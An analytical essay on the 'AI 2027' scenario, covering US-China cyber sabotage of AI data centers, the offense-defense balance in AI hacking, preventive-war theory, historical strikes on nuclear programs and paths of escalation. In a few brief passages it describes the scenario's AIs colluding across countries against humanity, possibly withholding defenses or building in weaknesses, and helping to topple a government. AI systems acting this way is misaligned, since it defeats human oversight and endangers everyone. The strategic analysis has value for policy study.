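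The American retaliation in February 2027 does no serious immediate damage, and the CDZ then holds 40 percent of China's AI compute, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. In the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project describes a "cyberwarfare deadlock" between the two sides by December 2027, but American attacks and the threat of them still slow DeepCent by about 25 percent. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AIs are slightly better than DeepCent's, and DeepCent's slowdown reaches 40 percent. Both slowdown figures include the time DeepCent loses to its own precautions.

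Dean (2025) gives separate estimates in *Security Forecast*, which cover both countries up to December 2027 but follow the race ending. He defines sabotage success as the percentage of a rival's progress multiplier that the attacker prevents. If DeepCent reached a multiplier of 90 instead of the 100 it would have reached without American attacks, American sabotage success would be 10 percent. He also estimates each side's hacking horizon, the length of task at which its best AI succeeds half the time. He measures length by how long the task would take five top human professionals.

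| Dean's estimates for the race ending | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sabotage slows DeepCent by | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Chinese sabotage slows OpenBrain by | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |

One of Dean's footnotes does not match these figures. In it, China reduces OpenBrain's multiplier in August 2027 from 27.78 to 25, a 10 percent loss, but his estimate for Chinese sabotage that month is 3 percent. The 10 percent figure is for the American attacks on DeepCent.

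If the two projects would otherwise advance at the same speed, one that loses 25 percent of its speed does three months' work in four, so it falls another month behind every four months. At 40 percent, it falls another 1.6 months behind in the same time. If Chinese sabotage also slowed OpenBrain by 5 percent, the gap would grow by 1.4 months instead of 1.6.

By this measure, the retaliation for Agent-2 achieves very little for most of 2027. Dean's estimates imply that American sabotage sets DeepCent back about ten days between February and August, while Chinese sabotage sets OpenBrain back about four. The effect is much larger in the slowdown ending. If the 40 percent slowdown lasts until the AIs make their deal in July 2028, DeepCent loses more than two and a half months of progress between December and the deal. That is more than the two-month lead that OpenBrain's committee feared losing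 in October.

### The first attack

The failure in February 2027 may look too convenient, because the United States ought to be able to do some damage. That month, the Pentagon regards Agent-2 as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, since thousands of copies can look for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. About 60 percent of China's AI compute, or 3 million H100-equivalents, is also still exposed outside the CDZ.

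The US could probably disrupt Chinese data centers outside the CDZ, but many of them would not belong to DeepCent. In mid-2026, DeepCent's group of companies uses almost half of China's AI compute, and much of the rest runs services such as social networks. If the group still used about half in February 2027, roughly four-fifths of the group's compute would be in the CDZ. Shutting down the other fifth for a few weeks would hardly slow the project. Attacks on other Chinese companies would punish China for the theft, but the President ordered the sabotage of DeepCent.

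Sabotage can also succeed without doing immediate damage. Dean expects both sides to begin covertly, because a fault that nobody notices can disrupt a project for weeks or months. But covert sabotage is a poor way to punish a theft, since China's leaders might not notice it.

The scenario's assumption that the CDZ is ready in time is less convincing. In Dean's account, DeepCent's researchers are still moving there in early 2027, and the site grows from 2 million H100-equivalents in February to 5 million in August. China can hardly seal the site completely while staff and equipment are still arriving. That alone would make a damaging American attack more plausible in the spring than in December. Dean estimates the opposite because he expects American AIs to improve so much by then.

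### China's weak reply

China barely retaliates in early 2027, and the story does little to explain why. Dean allows for Chinese attacks, but in April they slow OpenBrain by only 2 percent. He reasons that Chinese AIs are significantly worse at hacking, and that this outweighs the poor security of America's scattered data centers.

That reason fits the end of 2027 better than the spring. In the spring, DeepCent has just stolen the model that the Pentagon considered a critical advantage. Dean also estimates that in April each side's AI could replace a team of 15 top human hackers on tasks that take a working day. OpenBrain's AI is already better at longer tasks, but it pulls clearly ahead on day-long ones only in August, when it could replace 250 hackers and DeepCent's could replace 60.

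China may have other reasons to hold back. An obvious attack would probably set off a search for its remaining spy at OpenBrain. DeepCent also has more to learn from a rival that keeps making discoveries than from one it has disabled. China's leaders, having just gained so much from a theft, might not want to give the President a reason to try something worse than hacking. The AI Futures Project doesn't state these motives, but they make a small reply fairly believable for a few months. After August, China has much less to lose by attacking, but by then the gap in hacking ability is large.

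### Attacks on isolated sites

The best-known cyberattack on an isolated site is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts believe the United States and Israel built. It damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Iran had to remove about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and for months its engineers did not know why so many were failing.

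American officials reportedly estimated that the worm set Iran back by 18 months to two years. But some outside analysts concluded that it had little lasting effect, because Iran replaced the broken machines and the plant's total output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010.

Natanz is good evidence that an air gap can fail, and also that a protected site can lose many machines and keep working. A comparable loss at the CDZ in February 2027, a ninth of its chips, would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The site adds around 500,000 a month between February and August, so it would replace them in about two weeks. Spoiling a long training run might set DeepCent back more than destroying chips would.

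Stuxnet's makers also spent years preparing it, for a plant whose equipment changed slowly. In the race ending, only about ten months pass between the theft of Agent-2 and superintelligence. AI might shorten the preparation, but the CDZ would keep changing. But an attack in 2027 could matter even if it caused a much shorter delay than American officials claimed for Stuxnet. In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, so a two-month delay would double the gap.

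*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear program as another precedent. The United States reportedly tried a Stuxnet-like attack there at about the same time as Stuxnet, but it failed because the program was so isolated that the attackers could not reach its most important machines. The CDZ would probably be harder to sabotage than Iran's program, because its designers would know about Stuxnet, but easier than North Korea's, because they would have to bring in far more equipment.

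Writers on AI deterrence disagree about how well states could protect such sites. Hendrycks and colleagues, who make the comparison with Stuxnet, think preventing sabotage of AI projects is infeasible. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a sufficiently motivated military project could use data centers that neither hackers nor missiles could easily hit. A commenter on LessWrong argued that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks. The North Korean case supports the point about reliability, but the disruption at Natanz lasted for months.

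### How AI changes the balance

AI would help the Americans attack the CDZ and help China defend it. The AI Futures Project expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, and cites a 2019 theory paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), that paper examines what happens to cybersecurity when attackers and defenders both invest more.

When an attacker and a defender both invest more in finding a system's flaws, this can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker can use about 9 (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each finds 50 percent, the attacker can use about 25, but if each finds 99 percent, it can use only about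 1.

A defender with a worse AI loses much of that benefit. If the attacker found 99 percent of the flaws and the defender found 90 percent, the attacker could use about 10 percent of them. This example understates the defender's difficulty, because a single flaw may be enough for an attack, new software brings new flaws, and defenders have to repair the flaws they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* mainly covers organizations that neglect their security, and the CDZ would hardly be one of them.

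In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also expects defense to win in the end. He accepts that if only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker would find many bugs in the short term, but he argues that developers with equally good tools can find the bugs before they release the code. He expects flaws to survive mainly where security isn't critical, or where it is hard to specify what people want the software to do.

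Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most leading cybersecurity experts, and his evidence for falling bug rates comes from an AI-generated survey. Although he was writing about how humanity could defend itself against a hostile AI, his argument applies fairly well to the CDZ, because DeepCent's AI is never far behind OpenBrain's.

Kokotajlo (2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*) disagreed in online comments on Buterin's essay, saying he thinks offense generally beats defense "for AI-related stuff." This is in tension with the AI Futures Project's expectation about cyberdefense, although he was discussing AI conflict more broadly, including biological weapons. He feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, and said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. By that standard, DeepCent has a reasonable chance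 of protecting itself.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Tests of real AI systems show rapid gains for both attackers and defenders. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027 and also give defenders new tools. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws planted by the organizers. They found 77 percent and repaired 61 percent. A defender with the same results would leave more than a third of the flaws open to attack.

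The update called the future balance between attackers and defenders unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats it as an open question, partly because attackers can use the same tools as defenders to find flaws. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* expects AI to help both sides but warns that average criminals could gain an outsized advantage.

AI hacking has improved at least as fast as Dean expected. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AIs were very good at helping human hackers, but it was unsure how well they worked alone. Results from that spring largely removed the doubt. Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking problems. Dean had expected OpenBrain to reach a perfect score by December 2026. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also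 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute.

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, described these results to a congressional subcommittee in June. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used AI agents throughout their cyber operations. But he considered small utilities, hospitals and local governments with weak defenses the most exposed targets.

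Other experts expect much the same. For Axios' *The Big One* (2026), reporters asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several named utilities as a target. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, predicted "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy." Such attacks could do great harm to a country, but these predictions provide little evidence about whether anyone could disrupt an isolated military-grade site.

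The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* covered a wave of attacks on software that the AI industry relies on. The attackers stole information potentially worth billions of dollars and gained hidden access to developers' computers. Google linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea. The targets were commercial, so they are much more like OpenBrain in early 2027 than like the CDZ. If North Korean hackers could carry out such an attack, Chinese hackers with a copy of Agent-2 could probably slow OpenBrain by more than 2 percent.

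### Whether the later estimates are too high

No one has publicly tested AI hackers against a site like the CDZ, so the larger slowdown figures rest mostly on expert guesses. In January 2025, Dean asked about ten security professionals how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months, which he treats as a slowdown of about a third. The group's answer was a hacking horizon about 23 times as long as China's. Dean forecasts that OpenBrain's will be 50 times as long as China's in December 2027, so a 40 percent slowdown is a reasonable extrapolation for the race ending.

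The same figure is much harder to justify in the slowdown ending. In February 2028, OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. Dean assumes that hacking ability rises with the multiplier, and his figures would put the two companies' hacking horizons less than a factor of two apart. For August 2027, he gives OpenBrain a fourfold advantage, which slows DeepCent by only 10 percent. His method would therefore suggest an effect below 10 percent in February 2028, and an even smaller one in December, when the two sides' AIs are about equal.

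Some of the difference comes from counting DeepCent's precautions. Because DeepCent depends on one site, the CDZ, where a single failure could halt everything, it adds internal checks and backups that slow its work. OpenBrain can also use its extra compute to assign hundreds of thousands of AI agents to disrupting the CDZ. By February the agents are focusing on what the site needs from outside, including new chips and electricity, which an air gap does not protect.

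These factors could plausibly double or triple the effect, but 40 percent still looks high. Dean tentatively expected both sides to approach a limit favoring defense during 2028, but in the slowdown ending, American attacks become more effective early that year. A slowdown of 10 to 25 percent, much of it from China's own caution, would be easier to justify. At 15 percent, DeepCent would fall another month behind about every seven months, which would give OpenBrain little extra time to make its AI safe.

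The choice of figure could change which company is ahead. In Dean's forecast, the multipliers already reflect sabotage. If the same is true in the slowdown ending, DeepCent's multiplier of 150 would have been 250 without the attacks and precautions, above OpenBrain's 200. The AI Futures Project attributes OpenBrain's lead to its compute, but in that case the lead also depends on cyberattacks.

Cutting off the CDZ's electricity might slow DeepCent more than any attack on its computers, but the site runs on power from a nuclear plant. Chinese leaders who had put up with a year of hacking might respond very differently to an attack on the plant.

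## Whether either government would strike before the lead is decisive

A country that expects to fall behind a rival may attack while it still has a chance. Both governments in AI 2027 have this motive, and it has led to wars before. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon notes that the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon agreed that the motive was common but thought the usual account of it was incomplete.

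### Why a declining state might attack

War harms both sides, so two governments that could foresee its result would do better to agree on that result without fighting. A rising state has a particular reason to bargain because it doesn't want a war while it is still weak. It could offer its rival generous terms now and promise more later.

According to Fearon, nobody can hold a rising state to a promise not to demand better terms once it is stronger, and its rival knows this in advance. The declining state may therefore attack even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept. This can happen even if neither government is greedy, irrational or mistaken about the other. In AI 2027, the General Secretary's fear of being overthrown is of this kind, since no American president can guarantee what the next one will do with the power to overthrow him.

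Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to give the declining state a reason to fight. Let D be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of the stakes that fighting would destroy. If both states care about the long run, the declining one does better to fight when D × (1 − d) is greater than d. If a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no increase is enough, because D would have to be greater than 1, and a probability can't rise by that much.

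Powell's formula seems to rule out a preventive war between nuclear powers, but it assumes that a war would be just as destructive after the shift as before it, and AI 2027 does not. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, a war now would destroy half of what is at stake, and AI will raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent. Fighting now would give the rival 25 percent of the stakes on average (0.5 × 0.5). If a later war would also destroy half, the leader would settle for 45 percent (0.9 × 0.5), and the rival could keep 55 percent. But if AI let the leader win without doing any damage, the leader could demand 90 percent and leave the rival 10 percent, less than the 25 percent it could expect from fighting now.

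A decisive lead therefore creates a motive for war mainly because the leader could win with few losses. So the American hope of destroying China from within is more frightening to Beijing than a plan to build more missiles. Neither version of the calculation accounts for the possibility that war could leave a country worse off than surrender would, as a nuclear war might well do.

The speed of the shift also matters. If a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a sudden 40-point shift leads to an attack, but four 10-point shifts don't, because the two governments can adjust their terms after each one. Powell finds the same pattern in several kinds of conflict. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from a progress multiplier of 25 in August 2027 to superintelligence by the end of the year, while arms control talks usually take years.

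Fearon also describes how a rising state can avoid a preventive attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. The United States could share chips or model weights with China, but *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that national pride can make leaders reluctant to give up autonomy even when coordination requires it. China's theft of Agent-2 transfers some of the American advantage without American consent.

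*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory directly to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mostly because of the commitment problem. It calls such a war preemptive, although its argument is about preventive war.

### A simple test

These theories show why a government might want to attack, but a government also has to believe that the danger is real and that an attack would work. A rough test is that an attack pays if:

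q × s × L > C

Here q is the attacker's estimate of the chance that its rival's lead will become decisive, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent that. L is the loss avoided, and C is the downside of attacking, including the risk of a wider war.

The invented figures below illustrate China's choice about whether to attack American AI projects. Only their general direction comes from the story. L is 100, and C is 20 if Beijing sees a one-in-five chance that an attack would lead to a war as bad as losing the race.

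| Date | q | s | q × s × L | Does an attack pay at a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 5% | 60% | 3 | No |
| February 2027 | 15% | 50% | 7.5 | No |
| August 2027 | 40% | 30% | 12 | No |
| December 2027 | 80% | 10% | 8 | No |

The value of q rises as evidence of American progress accumulates, while s falls because OpenBrain tightens its security, its AIs get better at defense, and a finished model is easy to copy to other sites. In mid-2026 Beijing could do a lot of damage but has little reason to risk an attack, and by the time it has a strong reason, in December, an attack has little chance of success. The best moment for an attack is August, when China's hawks make their case in the story, but even then the expected benefit is only 12.

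Fairly modest changes would reverse the result:

- If Beijing were already 50 percent sure in February, the benefit would be 25.
- If an attack still had a 60 percent chance of working in August, the benefit would be 24.
- If China's leaders thought losing the race was twice as bad, because it would end their rule, the benefit in August would also be 24.
- If the attack cost only 5, it would pay in February, August and December.

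The last case is probably the most realistic. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a low chance of success does little to discourage an attacker if the attempt takes few resources. Some attacks on AI projects would take very few. This fits a story in which governments constantly hack each other but never fire a missile.

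The test leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence. Suppose Beijing is 50 percent sure in February that the danger is real and expects to know the truth by August. Attacking at once gives it an expected gain of 5 (25 − 20). If it waits, its chance of success falls to 30 percent, but it attacks only if the danger is real, so its expected gain is also 5 (0.5 × (30 − 20)). Even a government with good grounds to attack in February might therefore lose nothing by waiting six months, provided it would learn the truth in time.

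### China's wait through 2026

Critics such as linwen, who expected China to invade Taiwan once it learned of Agent-3, think that a frightened government would act quickly. For 2026, the story's version, in which China holds back, is easier to believe. OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic research only 50% faster that spring, which is little evidence that it will come to dominate. China also has the less drastic option of theft, and an attack would put OpenBrain on its guard.

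Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might have no interest in attacking American AI. They might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company, and so worry less about what the American government would do with it.

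Both reasons weaken in August 2027, when China loses its last spy and the gap seems likely to widen. Restraint is also harder to explain at that point because, as Mueller observes, a state that is losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If China crippled OpenBrain's data centers and the United States crippled the CDZ in return, China would have lost the weaker of the two projects. To deter such an attack, Washington would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind.

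States have also gone to war with poor prospects. Mueller cites Japan, which attacked in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in AI would feel much the same. In the test's terms, Japan's leaders had a low s but thought the alternative was intolerable. China's leaders in the story may feel that way by December.

### America's late strike plan

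The same test gives a different result for the United States. Because OpenBrain is ahead, Washington has little reason before October 2027 to fear that China will gain a decisive lead. If it puts the chance of that at 5 percent and gives a missile strike on the CDZ a 50 percent chance of success, the benefit of striking is 2.5 on the same scale, far below any plausible estimate of the harm from bombing a nuclear power.

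The October decision changes this. If OpenBrain gives up its lead to deal with Agent-4, q might rise to 50 percent and the benefit to 25. The story's participants reason in roughly this way. Continuing to race keeps q low without a war, but it means trusting a suspect AI, a drawback the test doesn't include. A president who wanted to avoid both war and relying on that AI would need a treaty.

It is harder to believe that the White House would wait until August 2027 to ask for a strike plan. Drawing up a plan takes little effort and carries little risk compared with an attack, and by then the CDZ has been an obvious target for a year. The Pentagon would probably have prepared something by the time of the theft in February, if only to give the President an alternative to cyberattacks. An earlier plan would make little difference to the plot, because having a plan is very different from using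 it.

In the discussion of *AGI probably not 2027*, one critic accepted that AI 2027 shows some incompetence in Washington but thought it still gave the executive branch implausible foresight. The critic admitted that anger about American tariffs might have affected this judgment. If the real White House is slower to understand AI than the fictional one, an early American strike is even less likely.

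### Whether anyone would see the danger in time

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience or concrete evidence of it. This could make them careless about losing control of AI, but it also makes a preventive war less likely. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, though either might take the risk if a rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves at great speed.

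Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Satellite images can reveal a data center, but not whether its chips are serving customers or running a hundred thousand automated researchers. In the story, China has a better source in its spy inside OpenBrain, but it loses that spy just as the most important changes begin.

If the American government told Beijing how far ahead it was, Beijing would have little reason to believe it. Fearon explains that governments have private information about their own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. A government with a large lead might hide it to avoid an attack, and one with a small lead might exaggerate it to get concessions. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. If the Americans showed Beijing how they could shut down its air defenses, Chinese engineers would fix the flaw.

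This makes a decisive lead hard to demonstrate before someone uses it, which helps explain why China neither attacks nor surrenders for most of 2027. Either would require confidence that it doesn't have. Delaney is more optimistic about China's foresight. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which is much higher than the illustrative q for August, although he doesn't tie that estimate to a particular month.

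A government could also overestimate its rival's progress. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI affects the risk of war more than how fast AI actually advances. If Beijing wrongly concluded that OpenBrain was weeks from superintelligence, it would have the same motive to attack as if it were right. In another chapter of the collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

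Sarah Kreps, a third contributor to the collection, thinks a long period of uncertainty before human-level AI is the most dangerous part of the race, because it gives governments many chances to misjudge each other. On her view, a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Powell's theory implies nearly the opposite, that a sudden shift in power is the most dangerous kind. The race in AI 2027 is fast but secretive, so it gets little of the benefit Kreps describes. Peace holds in 2027 more because the leaders have so little time to be sure of anything.

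### Whether the lead would be decisive

If AI could not give one country power over another, an attack would have nothing to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* argues that losing a race is much less frightening if the winner gains no decisive advantage. A low q likewise makes even a very effective attack a bad bet.

In his chapter of the RAND collection, written thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to produce the kind of shift that would justify a war. He writes that a country can protect itself as long as it can destroy some of an attacker's cities. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy but is still very dangerous to invade. AI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defense against them.

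Fearon doubts that AI could let a country disarm a nuclear rival or block its retaliation. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. The target could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. If AI made the oceans transparent, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, far from any American submarine hunter. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

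These are strong reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would let the United States conquer China. They apply less well to the slowdown ending, where China's own AIs help bring down its government, because a nuclear arsenal is of little use against that. Fearon considers AI-driven mass persuasion fanciful and expects better propaganda to produce mostly distrust and division. But a government can fall when its people and security forces are divided, even if nobody has persuaded them all of the same thing. Fearon concedes that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's command systems could make conventional attacks much more effective for a while.

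Vitalik Buterin reaches a similar conclusion from technology rather than nuclear strategy. In his July 2025 response to AI 2027, he objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. He argues that a world with such advanced technology should also have much better defenses, such as cleaner indoor air and early outbreak detection to counter engineered diseases. People could then protect themselves without matching the leader's AI in every respect.

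One reply is that AIs would have to design most of these defenses. By 2028 in the race ending, the best AIs in both countries are working together against humanity, and they could easily withhold the defenses or build in weaknesses. Buterin's argument therefore seems to need several AI powers that don't collude. That condition roughly holds in August 2027, when DeepCent is only two months behind and its AI hasn't yet made a deal with OpenBrain's. His case for defense is stronger when Beijing would have to decide whether to attack than when the AIs kill everyone.

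Kokotajlo is less confident in defense than Buterin. He would probably agree that the length of the gap matters, but they disagree about how long a gap is safe. If a country three months behind can still defend itself, China has a good reason to wait throughout 2027 and put its effort into keeping up. If AI research is moving so fast that three months amounts to years of progress, waiting is risky, but so is starting a war based on an estimate of that speed.

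### What governments did about nuclear programs

The nearest historical parallels are decisions about whether to attack a rival's nuclear program. In those cases too, a new bomb threatened to change the balance of power, and governments had to decide with incomplete intelligence.

| Possible attacker and target | How the target could hit back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | A huge army in Europe | No attack |
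| United States and China, 1963–64 | A large army, and possibly a wider war in Asia | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A large army and a few nuclear weapons | Threats, but no attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Very little, because Iraq was already fighting Iran | Attack |
| Israel and the United States and Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Missiles and drones, but no nuclear weapons | Attacks |

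The Soviet case shows how a government that waits to strike until a rival is close to a bomb can wait too long. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. American leaders also had moral objections to starting a war and no assurance that their few early bombs would win it.

In the Chinese case, the United States knew roughly what was coming. President Kennedy's government tried without success to interest the Soviet Union in acting against China's program. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risk of an attack. In the test's terms, L was too small, although an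 attack might have worked.

Five years later, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked them. This case is perhaps the closest to a strike by China or the United States on the other's data centers, because China already had nuclear weapons, though far fewer than either country has today.

Israel faced much less danger when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before the reactor had started operating. The attack destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then pursued enriched uranium in a larger, more secret program, whose extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether Israel delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one. An attack on an AI project could also provoke a greater effort. If China lost the CDZ, it might spread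 its chips among hidden sites and give AI an even larger share of its budget.

In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program and the United States joined in, bombing three sites, including the deeply buried plant at Fordow. American estimates of how long this set the program back ranged from a few months to about two years. In February 2026, Israel and the United States began another war against Iran. Heavy bombing of known sites had evidently not settled the dispute for even a year, but in AI 2027 a delay of a few months could be enough to decide the race.

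Governments have attacked rivals' weapons programs when the target couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and have held back when the target was a great power. This partly supports the restraint in AI 2027, but none of those programs promised its owner lasting power over every other state, so rivals had less to lose than they would from a decisive AI lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample, because the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than tolerate Soviet missiles nearby. The paper suggests that a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

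### RAND's exercises and its study of preventive attack

American officials have never had to make this decision about AI, but people can rehearse it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which uses a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants face an acute national security crisis that is also a sign that AI is about to transform the world, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through what it means for the United States. Girven, writing for the same RAND initiative, listed another scenario, Cyber Surprise, among the subjects of later reports.

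Exercises of this kind can show which responses Americans would consider once they knew they were in a crisis. Recognizing the crisis is most of the difficulty in AI 2027, and the exercises are less useful for judging whether a government would do that, because the organizers begin by telling everyone that the crisis has happened.

RAND has also studied preventive attack more systematically. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a framework of the conditions that push states toward such an attack and applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans across a wide range of tasks. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyzes three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

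The newsletter Import AI said the study's findings pose an awkward choice, because the risk of attack depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Researchers who warn governments about superintelligence may make them more careful in developing it, but may also give them a reason to bomb a rival's project. Import AI said most people would find it crazy not to tell leaders, but did not consider that a complete answer. Explaining the technology together with ways to verify an agreement might reduce the problem, since a frightened government could then seek an agreement instead of going to war.

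The other main finding of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* is less reassuring for AI 2027, because it holds that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the table, China becomes convinced only as it loses the ability to act. The leader avoids this problem because it knows what its own AI can do, so it has less doubt about what a rival's could do, and its AI makes its attacks more effective every month. If the finding is right, critics have focused on the wrong government, and the United States is more likely than China to start a war in late 2027.

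## How a conflict could escalate once the American lead is decisive

If OpenBrain is weeks from superintelligence and nobody has attacked yet, China could still threaten, blockade, bomb, bargain or give in, and it could try another option if one failed. AI 2027 covers this moment only briefly in both endings. Other writers have described it in more detail, although the fullest account is set in the 2030s and has the United States losing.

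### China's blockade in 2034

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, in which China waits until 2034 to blockade Taiwan. Romeo Dean, who also worked on AI 2027, wrote the story in three days. He admits that the endings are weak but still calls it a very central version of how AI might develop.

The blockade happens in the branch where AI improves slowly. AI companies automate coding in January 2033, but their AIs lack the judgment to run research alone. At a summit later that year, the two governments agree to keep a human in charge of military AI. Both secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is cheating. China then overtakes the West in AI chip production. Robots help build and run its plants, and Chinese companies pay $500 for an H100-equivalent that costs an American company $2,500.

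The conflict escalates in four steps:

1. In late 2034 the United States expects to lose the race and sabotages Chinese AI companies with less concern for secrecy.
2. After a few months China discovers the cyberattacks. It blockades Taiwan and strikes back through its spies in the American AI industry.
3. In the first half of 2035 China is about four months ahead and starts training a superintelligence. Drones and robots that the Americans have smuggled into China attack its data centers, but they don't stop the training.
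4. The superintelligence takes charge of nearly a billion robots and builds air defenses that can stop intercontinental missiles. The United States threatens missile strikes, China ignores the threat, and the United States surrenders.

The blockade has little effect on American compute. By 2034 much American chip production has moved to the United States, so the blockade cuts the supply of new chips by only 40 percent. If American compute would otherwise grow 1.6-fold a year, in line with Western chip production, the country would have about 8 percent less compute than expected after six months, around the time China's superintelligence is ready.

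The attacks on data centers are much riskier, yet China responds with sabotage and a military buildup. This is more plausible than it sounds because a country about to win has good reason not to widen the war. The United States would have the same reason in late 2027, although a president might find it politically impossible to ignore explosions on American soil.

The slow takeoff in the story gives China time to use its advantage in factories, but Dean doesn't think China is generally more likely to win. Dean has become less confident about China's progress in chipmaking machinery, and now gives it roughly a 30 percent chance of advancing as fast as in the story. If it advanced more slowly, the United States would stay ahead for longer and the roles would be closer to those in AI 2027.

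### The main paths

Dean's story combines several of the paths that critics and AI 2027's own authors have suggested:

| Path | Who describes it | What starts it | What the other side could do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | Quieter methods fail | Ignore the threat and finish its AI | A demand the leader can afford to meet |
| Blockade tied to a pause | *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* (blockade); Delaney (mutual limits) | Talks fail while the gap grows | Escort ships through, or keep racing with the chips it has | Limits on both countries' AI |
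| Strikes on data centers | *My Takeaways From AI 2027*; Delaney | Hacking fails to slow the leader | Strike data centers or chip plants in return | Fear of a wider war |
| Nuclear threats | Delaney | Conventional attacks fail or look hopeless | Treat the threat as a bluff, or put its own forces on alert | Fear of retaliation |
| Wider war involving Russia | *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | A long war in Iran ties down American forces | Fight in several regions, or give up Taiwan | An early end to the war in Iran |
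| Negotiated halt | Delaney | Attacks make racing look too dangerous | Cheat in secret | Hawks, or a lack of inspections |
| Surrender | *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | The loser's threats stop working | Impose its terms | Weapons that the winner can't neutralize |

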